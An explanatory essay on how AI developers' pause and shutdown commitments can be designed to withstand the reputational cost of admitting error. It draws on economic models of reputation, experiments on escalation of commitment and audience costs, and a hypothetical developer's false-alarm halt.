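# Designing AI pause and shutdown commitments that survive the cost of admitting error

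## What a pause commitment is and why reversing it is costly

A pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop some of its work on a system if a danger it described in advance appears before the safeguards are ready. Developers began publishing these promises in 2023. In 2026, two of the largest developers stopped some of their work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused parts of its training in August, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, delayed its next model in November. Governments have also acquired, or are seeking, the power to order developers to stop.

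A developer that has stopped will later have to restart, extend the stop, or admit that it need not have stopped. Each of these revises something the developer earlier announced with some confidence, and observers may conclude that it misjudged the danger the first time or that it is now giving in to its investors. The loss of perceived competence or honesty that follows a decision is its reputational cost, which is in addition to the ordinary costs of idle computers and late products. A reversal, meaning any act that undoes an earlier decision, can carry this cost even when it is plainly correct.

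Pausing after saying that no pause was needed is also a reversal. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic maintained in August 2026 that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. In November it announced the delay. A critic could reasonably call that a change of mind, and the company could reasonably answer that its August statement was conditional.

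### Halts, frameworks and orders

A halt is a pause or shutdown of the training, testing, release or use of an AI system, in whole or in part. The smallest kind closes a single training environment, one of the many simulated workspaces in which a model practises tasks, while the rest of the training continues. A larger one stops a whole training run. A halt on release keeps a model from the public while the company continues to work on it, as in the case described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The most disruptive halt withdraws a deployed model, which customers may have built into their own products. Removing or repairing a product already in use is called a recall. Halts of different sizes can happen together. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's measures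 in August 2026 ranged from single research workloads to its largest planned run. Scope matters for reputation because people outside the company are far more likely to notice a recall than a closed training environment.

Most pause commitments are part of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). The developer lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and promises to have certain protections in place before it goes further. If a model reaches a threshold before those protections are ready, the developer has to halt, and this condition, written in advance, is the trigger. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier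 Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same role for thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that nine of twelve companies had set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, though these counts predate a rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026. Some triggers are much more precise than others. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Microsoft promised to pause if it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", which is a matter of judgement. The Emirati company G42 committed to restricting release if its deployment safeguards are weak and to pausing development if its security is weak.

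Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". "Willing" describes a voluntary commitment and "required" a stop order. Under a voluntary commitment, the developer writes the trigger, runs the tests, decides whether the result counts and can amend the text. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". The accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI firms signed with President Trump in September 2026 is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A stop order is a binding instruction from a public authority to suspend, withdraw or recall a product or activity. The European Union comes closest to having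 one for AI models. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power is worded as a request, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had enforcement powers that include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman publicly raising the possibility of a recall that September. Comparable American powers were still proposals in December. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a plan to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in certain emergencies, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*,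 discuss three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

The two kinds of commitment overlap more than their definitions suggest. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and "comply with" it, so a promise the company wrote itself becomes a legal duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal requirements in California and the EU, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and in places goes beyond the law. A developer that expects a state to enforce its framework has some reason to word it loosely.

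### Four decisions and two errors

Concern for reputation can discourage a company from pausing in the first place, because declaring that a trigger has been met means admitting that the company has built something it cannot yet make safe. Anthropic gave a version of this worry as one reason for dropping its earlier pause commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause.

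A company that has paused must also decide whether to stay paused. Halts tend to come with an end date. Anthropic's November delay was for six weeks, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei left room to extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Once a company has published a date, an extension looks like a missed deadline, so announcing one takes some courage.

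The decision to restart depends on a restart condition, which is whatever must be true before the halted activity may resume. Concern for reputation can bias this decision in either direction. A chief executive who fears looking timid may restart too early, while an official who would be blamed for an accident may wait long after the evidence shows that the system is safe to restart.

The fourth decision is to withdraw, which means that a developer or regulator gives up the original finding or the rule behind it. A retraction is a public statement that an earlier finding, decision or rule should no longer be relied on. Retracting is harder than restarting because the developer or regulator has to identify the error, while a company can resume training without saying whether the halt was ever necessary. A retraction is also the only one of the four that warns others who may have copied the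 rule.

At each of these points the decision-maker can raise a false alarm, which is a halt that later evidence shows was not needed, or miss a hazard that should have led to a halt. Adjusting a trigger to make one error rarer generally makes the other more common, so the trigger has to reflect how bad each would be. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the loss from missing it and *F* the loss from an unneeded halt. Carrying on has an expected loss of *pM*, and halting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, leaving aside any loss from a needed halt. Halting is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed hazard would be fifty times as bad as an unneeded halt, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%.

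On those numbers, a developer that halts at a probability of 10% is behaving sensibly, even though nine in ten such halts will turn out to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's rules deliberately err on the side of caution. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies that reasoning to Astra, a model then in development. Under the company's monitoring rules, staff have 30 minutes after a highest-priority alert to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under rules like these, a false alarm is not a sign of bad judgement, because the halt may have been the right decision given what people knew at the time.

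People disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting, and much of the disagreement is about the size of *F*. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. If that is right, an unneeded halt harms the public as well as the company, and the cut-off should be higher than a simple comparison of lost revenue with catastrophe implies. The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, but it may still be correct.

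### Three reasons that look alike from outside

A decision-maker may reverse a pause for any of three reasons. The evidence may have changed, for example because engineers have built the missing safeguard or a better test has found no problem. The original decision may have been wrong, because somebody misread a result or set the threshold badly. Or the evidence may be the same, but pressure from customers, investors, a rival's launch or a minister's call has made the pause uncomfortable to keep. In all three cases the public sees the same notice that work has resumed, and the developer would prefer people to believe that the evidence changed.

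A small episode in Anthropic (2026), the company's public log of changes to its policy, shows how hard it is to tell whether a commitment was changed because the company learned something or because keeping it was inconvenient. By October 2024, Anthropic had completed a round of safety evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its own rules allowed. It disclosed the lapse and lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. A year's experience may have shown that quarterly testing was too hasty, three months may have been a poor choice from the start, or the deadline may simply have become a nuisance. The explanation fits the first two possibilities well, but nothing in the log rules out the third. In its current policy, Anthropic makes the same distinction for its published safety goals. It accepts changes that reflect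 a better understanding and promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it failed to reach it, but a reader who sees only the lowered goal cannot tell which has happened.

Commercial pressure does not always push towards restarting, either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's November announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and that its shares jumped on the news. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI's August pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and also that more researchers would have left without it. Such motives often coexist in one decision, and outsiders have few means of separating them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) notes that it is difficult to determine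 whether companies have kept their commitments at all, and calculates that a company with every leading practice found among its peers would still score only 51%.

Suppose an imaginary developer, Corvane, has promised to halt training if a model completes 20 of 50 simulated break-ins to computer networks. The model completes 23, so Corvane halts the run and announces it. In the second week, an engineer discovers that somebody had left a file of solutions on the test machines. She deletes it and repeats the test, and the model completes 11. During the same two weeks, Corvane's largest customer asks twice whether the model will be ready by June, and a rival releases a model of its own. The head of safety, whose team set up the faulty test, drafts a memo that recommends a restart and calls the second result "new evidence". The result is new evidence, but it also corrects the team's own mistake,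 and everybody at the meeting knows that the customer has been asking about June. The engineer, who wanted a third run first, believes the decision was made to satisfy the customer, while the finance director believes it was based on the lower score.

Corvane's website carries two notices, published seventeen days apart. In the first, Corvane announces that its model has reached a dangerous level of skill at hacking. In the second, it announces that training has resumed after further evaluation. Readers who trust the company will suppose that it fixed something, and those who don't will point to the rival's launch. Neither group would guess that the explanation was the file. Corvane could have published the same second notice if the repeat test had come back at 23 and it had given way to its customer. It could clear itself of that suspicion by publishing the whole story, but it would then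 look careless instead of weak, which it may not consider much better.

### What it means for a commitment to survive

A commitment survives the cost of admitting error if it leads to the decision the evidence supports even when that decision is embarrassing. For Corvane, with a sound repeat test at 11, this means restarting and giving the true reason, even though that reason reflects badly on its testers. If the repeat test had come back at 24, it would mean staying halted through June, even with the customer calling. A commitment that works in only one of these cases is biased toward either restarting or staying halted.

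A pause commitment should therefore be revisable, but only through a set procedure. A promise that nobody could revise would keep Corvane stopped indefinitely because of a stray file. Knowing this, its staff would have a strong reason never to record a score of 20, or to write a trigger that no model was likely to meet. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, though their procedures differ. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the company publishes a log. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its governance framework, with justifications, within 30 days. When it accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold, so that a later reversal can follow from the original decision and be less embarrassing for whoever made it. Without some procedure,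 Corvane could have rewritten its threshold as soon as it became inconvenient and restarted at 23.

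## How concern for reputation bends the decision to stop or restart

Even with a written procedure, somebody must judge whether a test result meets the stated condition, and that person has a reputation to lose. Economists have studied how concern for reputation affects decisions since the 1980s, mostly in firms and governments. In their models, observers cannot directly see how able a decision-maker is, so they judge her by what she does. She knows this and chooses with their judgement in mind, which can lead her to the wrong decision even if she is perfectly rational and fairly public-spirited.

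### Continuing in order to hide a mistake

Managers often keep putting money into a failing project because they chose it, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) explains this by managers' concern for their reputations, without assuming the reluctance to write off past spending that is commonly blamed. In the paper's model, a manager picks a project and later learns privately that it is going badly. Her employer doesn't see this news but can see whether she switches to something else. Since she would have no reason to abandon a good project, the employer infers from a switch that her first choice was poor, and therefore that she is less likely to be talented. So she continues whenever she would lose more from the damage to her reputation than she would gain from better results, even if the employer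 would much prefer her to switch.

The argument depends on the manager knowing something that her employer does not. Two of the same economists later tested this in the laboratory. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reported that this gap in knowledge plays a key role in when people escalate. That is mildly encouraging, because an organisation can change who knows what more easily than it can change how people feel about waste.

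Dur (1999), in *Why Do Policy Makers Stick to Inefficient Decisions?*, applied similar reasoning to governments. In his model, a politician enacts a policy that either succeeds or fails, and competent politicians succeed more often. She learns whether it succeeded, but the voters do not. She then continues or repeals the policy, and the voters revise their opinion of her before the next election. Because voters infer from a repeal that the policy failed, a politician who cares enough about staying in office never repeals a policy, even one that does more harm than good.

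If voters already know that the policy failed, however, they learn nothing new from a repeal, so the politician has no reason to avoid one. Dur also considers voters who have seen an early, unreliable sign of success. They think better of the politician, so she has more reputation to lose by repealing the policy and is more tempted to continue it. Similarly, a developer that is praised heavily in the first week of a halt may find it harder to lift the halt in the third.

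### How much harm a decider would tolerate

Suppose Corvane's head of safety had found the file of solutions herself and told nobody. She knows her halt was a false alarm. She can lift it, which would reveal the error, or keep it in place and let everybody believe the danger was real. Suppose also that competent deciders are right 90% of the time and ordinary ones 60%, that both kinds halt equally often, and that observers start with even odds that she is competent.

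If she lifts the halt, observers revise their belief by Bayes' rule, which weighs how often each kind of decider makes such an error:

P(competent | error) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

If she keeps the halt going and observers think anyone in her position would do the same, they learn nothing and their belief stays at 0.5. She therefore loses 0.3 by lifting the halt.

Let *V* be the dollar value to her of being thought certainly competent rather than certainly ordinary, and let *w* be the share of the company's losses that she feels as her own. If lifting the halt lowers others' belief in her competence by Δ, she will keep an unneeded halt going as long as the harm it does is less than *V*Δ/*w*. If *V* is $10 million over a career, *w* is 5% and Δ is 0.3, she will tolerate a loss to Corvane of up to $60 million. At $4 million a day, she would leave the computers idle for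 up to fifteen days to protect her reputation. The dollar figures are invented, but the formula does not depend on them. An official who bears almost none of the cost of a halt has a tiny *w* and might keep it going more or less indefinitely.

A decider has more reason to conceal a false alarm when observers expect her to be honest. If they believe that deciders always lift unneeded halts, they assume that a halt still in force was justified, and their belief in her rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. Lifting the halt would leave that belief 0.4 lower, and she would accept up to $80 million of harm to avoid the drop. Consistent honesty is therefore sustainable only if the unneeded halt would do more than $80 million of harm, while universal concealment requires less than $60 million. Dur shows that between those figures deciders must sometimes conceal and sometimes confess. If the harm were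 $70 million, they would conceal about 43% of their false alarms. Observers' belief in a decider who keeps a halt going would then be 0.55, and she would do equally well by keeping an unneeded halt or lifting it.

### When observers expect false alarms

Now suppose that Corvane has deliberately set its trigger low, so that most of its halts will be false alarms whoever is in charge. Say that 75% of competent deciders' halts turn out this way and 85% of ordinary deciders' halts, and that observers know both figures in advance. One false alarm then has much less effect:

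P(competent | false alarm) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.47

A false alarm under the low trigger lowers belief that the decider is competent by about 0.03, a tenth of the drop after the original error. The size of the drop depends on how much more likely an ordinary decider is than a competent one to make the mistake. An ordinary decider was four times as likely to make the original error, but is only about 1.13 times as likely to raise a false alarm. It would take eleven false alarms in a row to bring belief down to 0.2.

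| What observers know | What they expect deciders to do | Belief if she lifts the halt | Belief if she keeps it | Loss she would tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders are right 90% or 60% of the time | Conceal | 0.20 | 0.50 | $60 million |
| Deciders are right 90% or 60% of the time | Be honest | 0.20 | 0.60 | $80 million |
| 75% or 85% of halts are false alarms | Conceal | 0.47 | 0.50 | $6 million |
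| 75% or 85% of halts are false alarms | Be honest | 0.47 | 0.63 | $31 million |

The improvement is smaller where observers expect honesty. A competent decider's halts catch a real hazard 25% of the time, compared with 15% for an ordinary decider's, so when a decider seems to have caught one, observers raise their probability that she is competent to 0.63. Because most halts are false alarms for both types, she loses little by admitting one, but she still gains something by passing it off as a real catch.

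The calculation suggests that developers should publish the expected rate of false alarms along with the trigger, before any halt. Observers who didn't know about the low trigger would judge Corvane's halt by the 90% and 60% figures and cut their belief to 0.2. If the company explained the base rate only afterwards, the explanation would sound like an excuse.

The suggestion works only if observers know the two rates and believe them. AI developers have carried out too few large halts for anyone to estimate the rates from experience. A developer would have to derive them from how its tests perform, and critics might suspect it of choosing flattering numbers. The rates must also be close together. If they were 50% and 90%, a single false alarm would lower belief to 0.36. Finally, a low trigger is an excuse only for false alarms caused by caution. Corvane's false alarm came from the stray file,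 and observers could reasonably think that competent teams make that kind of mistake much less often.

Dur's model suggests another remedy, which is to let observers see the evidence when the decider does. If the result of Corvane's repeat test went straight to an outside body, confidence in the head of safety would fall whether or not she lifted the halt, so she would have no reason to prolong it. But she would have a reason not to repeat the test. A government that fears losing power may gather too much or too little information about its own programmes, according to *Governmental Failures in Evaluating Programs*. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) also defends some secrecy, on the narrower ground that confidentiality insures advisers against the consequences of failure when career fears keep them from taking worthwhile risks. Publishing the result but not the tester's name would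 preserve some of the benefits of both openness and confidentiality, although everybody in a small safety team would know who the tester was.

### Newcomers, veterans and changes of mind

Career stage also affects how a decision-maker responds to evidence. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, describe a manager who adjusts her investments as news arrives and wants to look like a fast learner. Able managers receive more precise news, so they have good reason to depart further from the initial shared belief. A newcomer therefore exaggerates what she has learned to resemble them. After several rounds, a large adjustment mainly shows how wrong her earlier ones were, so she becomes too reluctant to make changes. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, attributes the difference to the fact that a newcomer has no reputation at stake in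 the belief she inherits, whereas a veteran is defending her own position.

A newly appointed head of safety at Corvane might thus press for a halt when the model completes 15 break-ins, well short of the threshold of 20. The colleague who chose that threshold, and who has told the board for two years that the model was nowhere near it, might find reasons to discount a score of 23, though the evidence would be good in both cases.

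*Policy Gambles* (Majumdar and Mukand, 2004) models a similar drift in governments over an electoral term. Early on, a government that worries about its reputation enacts policies that are too conservative or too radical, including some experiments that both it and the voters know are unlikely to work. Later it persists with the policies it has adopted, even when everybody can see the evidence that they have failed. This is a problem for the remedy of showing observers the evidence, which works in Dur's model, where the politician stops hiding a failure once the voters know about it.

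Li disputes the assumption that changing one's mind always looks bad. In her model, an expert makes an early report and a final one, each based on a private signal, and the later signal is more accurate. If everyone reports truthfully, an expert's reputation is highest after two correct reports, followed by a wrong report and then a right one, a right report and then a wrong one, and two wrong reports. A mediocre expert whose signals conflict can follow the more accurate one and admit that he has changed his mind, or he can repeat his first report and hope it was right.

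A mediocre expert may often repeat his first report even when he has better evidence against it. Li works through a case in which only one expert in a thousand is talented. The talented expert's first signal is right 95% of the time, and his second is always right. The other 999 have a worthless first signal and a second that is right 90% of the time. When a mediocre expert's signals conflict, he still repeats his first report about half the time because he wants to seem talented, even though so few experts are.

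If talented experts improve faster than mediocre ones, they trust their later information more and are readier to reverse themselves. An expert who has just changed his mind is then more likely to be talented than one who has not, provided the rewards for being thought highly accurate are steep enough. Li expects such rewards when a wrong decision would be catastrophic, as is plausibly true of decisions about dangerous AI systems. But if mediocre experts improve faster, both kinds repeat their first report whenever it carries enough weight as a sign of talent, and the final report becomes useless. A developer therefore cannot assume that outsiders will admire a reversal. It would help to show them why the second test was better than the first, as Corvane could do by describing the file.

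Li also considers having the expert report only once, at the end, which removes any incentive to look consistent. But this loses the early signal, and asking for both reports at the end does not recover it, because the expert gives the same answer twice. For a safety team, waiting is also risky, because the early report may be the warning. Li finds that reporting in sequence is better when the decision depends on a very precise estimate, even though some final reports will be distorted.

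### Missing, prolonged and showy halts

These pressures mostly push deciders to stick with an earlier choice, so whether they favour halting or continuing depends on what the decider chose first. If a company has told the public that its model is safe to train, a first halt would be an embarrassing reversal, and the manager Kanodia and colleagues describe would continue training. She would likewise maintain a halt that the company had already begun.

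Staying silent can also help a reputation. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, model an analyst who chooses when to issue a prediction. Issuing one hurts his reputation in the short run, and hurts it more the later he does it, while keeping quiet gradually improves it. A warning that an AI model has become dangerous resembles such a prediction, so a safety team that raises no alarm may gradually gain standing, and may lose more by speaking up the longer it waits.

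The opposite error is to stay halted for too long. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, study an expert who recommends either a safe option, after which nobody finds out whether she was right, or a risky one with a visible outcome. For someone deciding whether to restart, staying halted is the safe option in this sense. Let *G* be the reputation she gains if the restart goes well and *L* the reputation she loses if it goes badly. If reputation is all she cares about, she recommends a restart only when her confidence that it will go well exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). With the beliefs from the first calculation, *G* is 0.1 and *L* is 0.3, so she waits until she is more than 75% sure.

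A better reputation makes the expert more cautious. If observers start out 90% sure that she is competent, a success raises their belief by only about 3 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 21, so she waits until she is 87% sure. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this holds whenever, as an expert's reputation improves, the penalty for failure grows by more than any increase in the reward for success.

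The formula does not include how much damage an accident would do. An official who restarted only when she was 75% sure the system was safe would be too timid if an unneeded halt and a missed hazard were equally bad. She would be reckless if a missed hazard were fifty times as bad, because she should then halt at a 2% chance of a hazard and wait to restart until she is about 98% sure the system is safe. An expert who thinks only of her reputation can therefore be too slow to restart a harmless system and too quick to restart a dangerous one. Bonuses for success make the second error worse. A bonus worth as much to her as 0.2 of belief would lower her cut-off from 75% to 50%, and a company that pays people for launching products already offers something close to such a bonus.

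Concern for reputation can also lead developers to make halts that achieve very little. *Busy Doing Nothing*, an economic model of inefficient policies, describes politicians who cannot achieve a real reform and adopt an ineffective policy to disguise the difficulty. Similarly, a developer that has failed to build a safeguard might suspend the release of a model that it had not planned to release until the autumn anyway. It would appear vigilant while giving up almost nothing, and it would still lack the safeguard.

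Making halts easy to cancel might solve several of these problems, but it could also worsen the advice on when to halt. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2012) models a government that starts a reform on an expert's advice, receives imperfect news about it midway, and may then cancel it. Once the government cancels, nobody learns whether the reform would have worked, so nobody can hold bad advice against the expert. Less well-informed experts respond by recommending the reform more often. If the midway news is imprecise and those experts are poorly informed, the government can be worse off than if it had committed itself to receiving no midway news.

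Similarly, a tester with a weak case might recommend a halt, expecting management to cancel it before anyone establishes whether the hazard was real. Corvane could prevent this by finishing the investigation even after it restarts. Liu and Sanyal instead suggest giving the decision to someone whose leanings are publicly known, so that experts can predict how she will react to news that arrives midway. They add that this may explain why some officials in charge of reforms seem oddly rigid.

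### Credibility and the freedom to correct

Concern for reputation can also improve the decision to stop or restart. The engineer at Corvane wanted a third run of the test, and a head of safety who feared looking foolish would have had good reason to pay for it. Visser, Swank and Suurmond (2004) analyse this benefit in *On the bad reputation of reputational concerns*. In their model, working harder makes able people better informed but achieves nothing for the less able. If people do not know their own ability, concern for reputation benefits society because it makes them investigate. If they do know it, the concern can help or harm society, because the less able take unconventional and inefficient decisions to pass for able, while the able work even harder to distinguish themselves.

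If observers never held a false alarm against testers, testers would have less reason to look for stray files. Corvane could instead judge the quality of a test separately from its result, so that a careful team suffers little for a false alarm and a careless team is in trouble even when its halt turns out to be justified.

A reputational penalty for reversal also makes promises believable. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis between two states whose leaders choose at each moment to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, the approval she loses at home for abandoning a public commitment, which grows as the confrontation continues. A leader who did not mean what she said would not want to let this loss grow, so the other side can learn about her resolve from her persistence. The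 side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. *International Crises and Domestic Politics* links audience costs to competence. Its voters judge their leader's ability by the outcome of a crisis, and her declarations are credible only if she suffers at home for breaking them.

Rivals and regulators have more reason to believe a developer's commitment to pause if restarting early would humiliate the developer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, calls a commitment credible if adversaries believe the state will uphold it. Besides costly signals, it discusses "foreclosure guarantees", which make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. A developer could similarly give an outside body physical control over its computers. This would be very convincing, but if the halt turned out to be a false alarm,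 the developer would have to persuade the outside body to let it restart.

*Governmental Failures in Evaluating Programs* finds that when a programme may work better if people expect it to last, a government should sometimes commit itself to continuing one that it believes has failed. A pause that several developers observe together could be such a case, because each will hold back only while it expects the others to. If one left as soon as its own evidence improved, the others might leave too, whatever their evidence showed.

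A commitment can help even when it is not fully credible. *Imperfect Credibility versus No Credibility of Optimal Monetary Policy* (2020) compares a central bank that decides afresh each time with one that has announced a plan but may abandon it. Even when the bank is very unlikely to keep to its plan, most of the gains from commitment remain. In one comparison, inflation initially jumps by 4.9 without commitment and by 2.5 with a barely credible commitment. The result depends on how expectations affect prices, so it does not carry over directly to AI, but it is some evidence that a promise with an exit clause can still be useful.

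Penalizing every reversal, whatever the reason, is a poor way to make a commitment credible. Suppose Corvane has promised to stay halted for twenty more days and each day costs it $4 million, so restarting now is worth $80 million. It would gain that money whether the repeat test came back at 11, when it should restart, or at 24, when it should not. A loss of public trust worth $100 million would deter both restarts, and one worth $50 million would deter neither. If Corvane expected to pay for part of any accident, restarting at 24 might be worth only $65 million to it, and a penalty between $65 million and $80 million would then stop the bad restart and allow the good one. Nobody can adjust public disapproval that finely, but an audience that could see the score could instead reserve its disapproval for a restart at 24.

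## How audiences judge people who change course

People may disapprove of a change of course even when it is the right decision, which would account for much of the difficulty of admitting error. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on changing course since the 1970s. Some ask volunteers to make a choice, tell them that it went badly and see whether they stick with it. Others describe a change of course to members of the public and ask what they think of the person who made it. The decision-makers in these experiments are financial officers, chief executives and politicians, so the direction of an effect is more informative for an AI developer than its size.

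### Sticking with one's own choice

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment. In it, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois allocated money for an imaginary company. Some students chose which of the company's two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All the students then read five years of results, which were good or bad for the chosen division, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions.

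Students gave more to the earlier choice if they had made it themselves, and more after bad results than after good ones. Those who had personally picked a failing division gave the most. The effect of having made the choice oneself was 0.49 in Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within them. At that size, a randomly picked student who had made the choice would give more than a randomly picked student who had not about 64% of the time.

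Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with the same materials and 400 people recruited online. People again favoured a choice they had made themselves (*d* = 0.41), but they gave more after good results than after bad ones, the reverse of what the students did.

| Average given to the division chosen earlier, out of $20 million | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
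|---|---|---|
| After good results | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| After bad results | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

The people in the bottom row mostly behaved sensibly, giving the failing division less than half of the money on average. Those who had chosen that division gave it about $1.4 million more than those who hadn't. But people favoured their own choice by even more when it had done well and they had no mistake to justify. This looks more like ordinary attachment to one's own opinion than an effort to hide an error. Someone who picked the consumer division presumably thought it had promise, and five bad years may not have changed her mind completely.

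Another attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), tested 365 people and found no escalation. Participants "simply invested more in more promising projects". Dhanda and colleagues point out that these participants spoke Polish and worked from translated materials, which might account for the difference.

There is more evidence that past spending keeps people committed. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* reports that a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, covering more than 160 studies, found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more when they have already put in money or time. This gives an AI developer reason to expect more resistance to a halt late in a training run than early in one, whatever the test results are.

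One remedy is to have someone else make the second decision. Most advice on managing escalation came from studies of students, so Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested that advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for separating the two decisions. The table suggests that the gain would be modest, since people who inherited the failing choice gave it $1.4 million less than those who had made it, or 7% of the money available.

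### What observers think of someone who persists

Sleesman and colleagues complained that researchers had neglected the social reasons for escalation. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) studied one such reason, that other people may admire persistence. They had 429 American adults read about a chief executive whose product was 90% developed when a competitor launched a better one. In one version the executive paid to finish the inferior product, and in the other the executive abandoned it. In earlier research on nearly identical scenarios, over 85% of volunteers declined to invest when no money had yet been spent, so by that standard finishing was the worse decision.

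Readers still gave higher ratings for integrity (*d* = 0.41) and benevolence (*d* = 0.40) to the executive who finished. The difference in rated ability was much smaller (*d* = 0.18) and could have been due to chance. Readers also thought the persistent executive was funnier, which nothing in the story justified, so part of the effect may reflect a generally favorable impression.

In a second experiment, the same researchers found that people acted on this opinion when their own money was at stake. Each of 602 observers received a small bonus and could send any part of it to a stranger who had supposedly either persisted or quit in the same scenario. The researchers tripled whatever the observer sent, and the stranger could return some of it. Observers sent 29% more to strangers who had persisted than to those who had quit (*d* = 0.34).

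This trust was slightly justified. When 1,589 other people made the choice themselves, those who persisted planned to return 35% of the money, and those who quit planned to return 31%. An observer who knows nothing else about a person therefore has a slight reason to prefer one who persists.

A developer that abandons a nearly finished training run is in much the same position as the executive who cut the company's losses. Observers may think it less principled for stopping, even if they would have advised it to stop. They might be more forgiving if the developer had spent little on the run. In a dissertation that reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who persisted after an investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, the pattern reversed.

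Umphres found a clear difference in perceived competence, but Dorison and colleagues did not. This disagreement matters because the economic models of reputation depend on competence. The integrity ratings suggest a separate penalty for seeming like someone whose word is unreliable. If Corvane published its expected rate of false alarms, it would protect its testers from the charge of incompetence but do little for a chief executive whom people saw as inconsistent.

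### Leaders who go back on their word

Political scientists have studied this second penalty most closely, because the theory of audience costs depends on it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that the public punishes leaders who make a threat and back down. In experiments embedded in opinion surveys, respondents read about a president's handling of a foreign invasion and then judged the president. They were less approving of a president who had threatened force and backed down, across a wide range of circumstances, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation.

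When Tomz asked respondents why they disapproved, 72% said it was because the president had said one thing and done another. Excluding those who thought the president was incompetent for misreading the situation lowers the share to 61%.

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that this kind of comparison mixes two reasons for disapproving of a president, the inconsistency and the original threat of force. They called disapproval of the threat a belligerence cost and designed an experiment to separate it from disapproval of the inconsistency. They also looked at differences within the audience, reasonably expecting hawks and doves to object to different things.

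The same confusion could arise over a halt. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of Corvane's customers would approve of the company if it had never halted, 50% if it halted and stayed halted, and 46% if it halted and then restarted. Corvane has already lost 10 points by halting and would lose only 4 more by restarting. Someone who compares only the first and last figures will attribute all 14 points to the restart. A chief executive who makes this mistake will be too reluctant to restart, and she may also blame the restart for anger about the halt.

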